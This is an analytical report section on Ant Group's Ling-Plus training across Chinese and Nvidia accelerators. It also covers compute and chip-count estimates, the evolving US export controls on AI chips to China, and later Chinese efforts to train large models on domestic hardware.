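The table of chat results lists Ling-Plus's scores separately for Device A and Device D. Ant's team calls the two sets "almost identical", and on 18 of the 22 benchmarks they differ by less than a point. On MMLU, for example, the scores are 82.33 for Device A and 82.52 for Device D. Device A has the higher score on 12 benchmarks and Device D on nine, so neither has a consistent advantage.

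The largest gap is on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, where Device A scores 33.3 and Device D 26.7. The test has only 30 questions, so the gap is two correct answers. A tiny rounding difference can change one word in a long solution and, as a result, everything after it, so a gap of this size is weak evidence about either chip.

It isn't clear what the columns compare. Ant could have pre-trained the model twice, once on each device, but that would have roughly doubled the cost, and the paper describes a single run across five kinds of hardware. Ant could also have pre-trained one model and then done its chat training separately on each device, since the team says it prepared versions of that process for different platforms. Or it could have run the same finished model on both devices.

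The last explanation best fits the team's description of the model "using different AI accelerators". It also fits the size of the differences. Excluding AIME, the average gap is 0.43 points, and Ant reports an average deviation of less than 0.5% when it evaluates models on different clusters. But separate chat training could produce similar gaps, so the scores don't show which explanation is right.

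If the columns only compare running the model, they are no evidence that Device A trains models as well as Device D. They would be some evidence if Ant did the chat training separately on each device, but only for that short final stage. Either way, Ant had already pre-trained the model on all five kinds of hardware, so its scores can't show how good it would have been if trained on Device A alone.

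## Does the result undercut export controls and the idea of a hardware bottleneck?

People who say that hardware limits AI progress may mean that a company can't train a good large model without H100s or H800s, or that a company with less total computing power falls behind whichever chips it uses. Ant's work counts against the first claim, although its run included some premium GPUs. It has little bearing on the second, because Ling-Plus was a small run compared with the largest of its time.

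### From better chips to more chips

Grok-3, which the American company xAI released in February 2025, was the first model known to have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Ling-Plus took about a sixtieth of 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's main projection was that the compute used in the largest runs would grow 4.6 times a year, and that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. If that growth continued, the largest runs of late 2026 used more than ten times as much compute as those of early 2025.

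Ant's cost figures give a rough idea of what a 10²⁶ FLOP run would need. They imply an average speed of 208 TFLOP/s for Device D and, if the cheaper system used only Device A, 66 TFLOP/s for that chip. For a run of 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

chips needed = 10²⁶ ÷ (average speed in FLOP per second × 7.8 million)

| | Device D | Device A |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed (TFLOP/s) | 208 | 66 |
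| Chips needed | 62,000 | 194,000 |
| Cost at Ant's prices (billion yuan) | 3.7 | 2.9 |

Device A is still 20% cheaper, but the company has to find, power and connect more than three times as many chips. Both chip counts are probably too low for software like Ant's, because larger clusters break down more often and spend more time moving data. Better software would reduce the counts. At the utilisation DeepSeek reached on H800s and Huawei on its Ascend chips, the run would need about 37,000 of Device D or 116,000 of Device A.

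Chip supply is another difficulty. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party cites an estimate by US officials that Huawei could make at most about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. If Device A is Huawei's Ascend 910B, a single run of 194,000 chips would take nearly all of them. SemiAnalysis's estimate of Huawei's 2024 shipments is much higher, at 507,000. Some of the difference may come from chips made abroad. According to the committee, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made nearly three million copies of a key part of the 910B for a Chinese design firm, Sophgo, which diverted them to Huawei, so a chip designed in China may still depend on a foreign factory.

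Supply has grown since. In the state-run Global Times article *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, Chi and Xu (2026) put shipments of data-centre accelerators at about 2 million in the first half of 2026. That figure seems to include foreign chips, and many companies share the supply, using it to run models as well as train them.

### How the rules changed after the paper

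In April 2025, a month after Ant's paper, the US government halted sales of the H20, which is probably the chip the paper calls Device E. It allowed them again three months later, as Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In January 2026 it began to consider licences for the H200, a more capable chip from the same generation as the H100.

According to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), sellers had to certify that exports to China wouldn't significantly delay American orders and that total shipments there wouldn't exceed half of those to US users. The chips also had to pass through a testing laboratory in the United States, where the government could collect a 25% tariff. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the policy would let Chinese companies buy almost a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories would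 make that year.

Few H200s reached China at first, partly because China set its own limits. Tang and Tran describe reports that the Chinese government approved some purchases only if the buyer also bought domestic chips, in a "70:30" ratio, and told companies to avoid foreign chips unless they really needed them. In July 2026 a US official said that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). China approved the first imports case by case in August, but companies had to keep most of their allowance, apparently up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

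Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H100's generation in the third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle. Nvidia's November forecast included no further licensed sales.

The same month, the US government also restricted computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Under a rule in force since 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that they know will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million on the performance scale that the US has used for chips since 2022. Data centres already above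 the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

An H100 scores about 15,800 on that scale, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. At the speed implied by Ant's costs for Device D, 760 chips could do about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, roughly three-quarters of the compute used to train Ling-Plus. The rule therefore starts to apply to training runs about the size of Ant's, which are far smaller than those for the largest models.

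Congress has considered going further with the Chip Security Act, which would make companies verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations. The bill was still going through Congress in April 2026, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

### The argument that software weakens the controls

Before Ant's paper appeared, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) argued in *Whack-a-Chip* that better software lets companies get round limits on hardware. Their main example is Hunyuan-Large, an MoE model that the Chinese company Tencent trained on H20s, which Nvidia could then sell legally in China. Tencent's published code shows that it got the most from these chips by using 16-bit arithmetic, dividing the model's parameters and training state among many chips, and letting the chips exchange data directly. The H20 also had more memory than the usual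 H100, which made it easier to fit a large model.

Gupta and colleagues argue that if the US lowers its performance limit, manufacturers will design chips just below the new limit and developers will learn to use them. They propose that the government instead identify harmful uses of AI and regularly test what developers can achieve on restricted hardware. They also predicted that software would be the biggest obstacle to using Chinese chips, which fits the trouble Ant had moving its training run between platforms.

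Ant's paper strengthens their case, because its engineers got a competitive model from a mixture of chips that probably included Chinese ones. But Gupta and colleagues understate the gap between the H20 and the H100. They put the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, while its peak arithmetic speed is only about 15% of the H100's. Tencent would have had to make up most of that difference with more chips or more time. The H20 was also an American product, so the US government could cut off the supply, as it did for three months in 2025.

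Chatham House, a British policy institute, makes a similar argument about efficiency and adds that smuggling makes the controls hard to enforce. It argues that countries benefit from AI by using it widely, which doesn't always require the largest models. It accepts that the controls have reduced the computing power available to Chinese companies. It recommends combining the controls with limits on large training runs and checks on who uses advanced models through the cloud.

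### The argument that the controls still matter

Defenders of the controls reply that efficiency also helps whoever has more chips. Suppose one company has 10,000 accelerators and its rival has 100,000 of the same kind. If both adopt a design that needs a third as much compute, as Ant estimated for MoE, each can do work that used to take three times as many chips. The rival still has ten times as much compute, which it can use to train a larger model or run more experiments.

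This is a good reply if the controls are meant to preserve an American lead, but a weaker one if they are meant to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach. As methods improve, that ability takes less compute, so a company with restricted hardware will eventually have enough, even if its rivals are further ahead by then. The controls can only delay this. Tang and Tran point out that the US has never settled whether it wants to cap China's abilities, slow their growth or influence how they develop. Much of the disagreement about Ant's result depends on which of these goals people have in mind.

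The House committee makes a different case for the controls, based on how much Chinese AI still depends on foreign supplies. Chinese companies spent $38 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment and services in 2024. They can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits. The committee also found that China's main memory maker had not begun mass-producing high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Chinese developers also rented American chips abroad. The committee cites reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was deploying about 36,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips in Malaysia through a cloud provider.

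The committee concludes that China "could not field a competitive AI industry" without these supplies and without copying American models. This goes further than its evidence, which shows that Chinese companies use foreign supplies heavily but not how well they would do without them. The committee was also campaigning for tighter laws, and its report predates the restrictions on rented computing.

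Critics also worry that export controls push China to build its own chip industry. The controls probably do, but events in 2026 suggest that relaxing them wouldn't reverse that push. China restricted purchases of the H200 even when the US allowed them. Tang and Tran expected this, and describe the imports as a temporary bridge while domestic production grows.

### Later training on Chinese chips

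Huawei gave a clearer demonstration than Ant's a month later, in April 2025, when it described Pangu Ultra, a dense model with 135 billion parameters trained on 8,192 Ascend chips. Clark, in *Import AI 409*, calls the model competitive but not world-leading. It beat DeepSeek-V3's base model on HumanEval and MATH, but lost or tied on MMLU and some other widely used tests. Clark says it was trained on 12.3 trillion tokens, although the stages listed add up to 13.2 trillion. Either figure implies about 10²⁵ FLOP, more than six times the compute of Ling-Plus.

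Pangu Ultra shows that Chinese-designed Ascend chips could handle a training run that used far more compute than Ant's. The model took about three times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 for broadly similar results, probably in large part because it was dense. Clark adds that the chips contained foreign components, so the run didn't show that China could do without foreign suppliers.

The leading developers progressed more slowly. According to *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026), companies widely used domestic chips to run finished models in June 2026, but no top Chinese model was known to have been pre-trained on them. Developers were only beginning to move the earlier stages of training to domestic hardware.

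Chi and Xu list several such efforts:

- Meituan, a delivery company, finished training LongCat-2.0 in June on a cluster of 50,000 domestic accelerators. If each ran at Device A's implied speed, the cluster could do about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, a quarter of the 10²⁶ level.
- China Telecom released Xing4.1-Preview in December, after training it entirely on 8,192 of Huawei's newer Ascend 910C chips. It has 285 billion parameters, almost the same as Ling-Plus, and activates about 17 billion. Engineers adapted the model and software to the chips, which raised training speed by 15% to 30%.
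- ByteDance said it had completed pre-training of its Seed-OSS models on domestic chips.

Xing4.1 comes closest to what the press said Ant had achieved, a model of about 300 billion parameters trained entirely on Chinese chips. But Chi and Xu list only successes, and companies have little reason to publicise runs that failed or that they had to move back to Nvidia hardware. Their list shows that training on domestic chips is possible at this scale, but not how reliable or expensive it is.

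Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in November 2026 that the company was training its next Qwen model on chips from its subsidiary T-Head. TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026) doesn't give how much of the training runs on T-Head chips. The House committee had earlier cited a report that Alibaba was training Qwen models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, so the company may be using both.

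The porting work may also be getting easier. Chi and Xu report that FlagOS, a shared software system from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, supports 35 kinds of AI chip and that developers can adapt a new model to 12 of them within a day. Adapting a model here probably means getting a finished model to run, which is much easier than making training behave identically on different chips.

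Efficiency gains helped MiniMax build its new M4 model, but the total amount of computing remained a problem. In December 2026, the company's founder, Yan Junjie, gave M4 only 50 out of 100 and said limited computing power had been the biggest constraint in building it. He said the team had made the model 55 times more efficient in two months, partly by having it use only about 0.2% of the data in its attention calculation.

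### What Ant did next

Ant also used its efficiency gains to train larger models. Ling-1T, released in autumn 2025, has a trillion parameters and activates about 50 billion of them. *Every Activation Boosted* reports 20 trillion tokens of main pre-training data for Ling-1T, which implies about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly four times the compute of Ling-Plus. Ling-flash-2.0, from the same family, roughly matched the paper's 36-billion-parameter dense comparison model while activating less than a seventh as many parameters, excluding those that convert tokens to and from numbers.

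The hardware Ant disclosed for this family was Nvidia's, and Ant trained the models in FP8, which Devices A and B don't support. Chen Liang, an engineer on the Ling team, told Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, that FP8 training was sometimes slower than 16-bit training at first because converting numbers between the formats took so long. The team sped it up by combining some conversions with other calculations.

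Ant's later choices don't support the idea that it had stopped needing Nvidia, but they don't show that it abandoned domestic chips either. Ling-3.2-flash, released in November 2026, has 560 billion parameters and activates 25 billion of them, slightly fewer than Ling-Plus activates. TechNode's *Ant launches Ling-3.2-flash multimodal model with million-token context* (2026) doesn't name the chips Ant used to train it.

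### Why Chinese models are still competitive

Shen describes Chinese models as increasingly competitive with American models, even though China's AI hardware still lags well behind. If computing power were a strict limit, Chinese models should be far behind too.

But that doesn't show how well Chinese companies can do with restricted hardware, because many of them had access to better chips. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are more advanced than the H200 and can't legally be sold to China by Nvidia under US rules. An export lawyer told the outlet that this training may have taken place in data centres abroad. The quality of Chinese models may therefore partly reflect weak controls, not only efficient software or good domestic chips.
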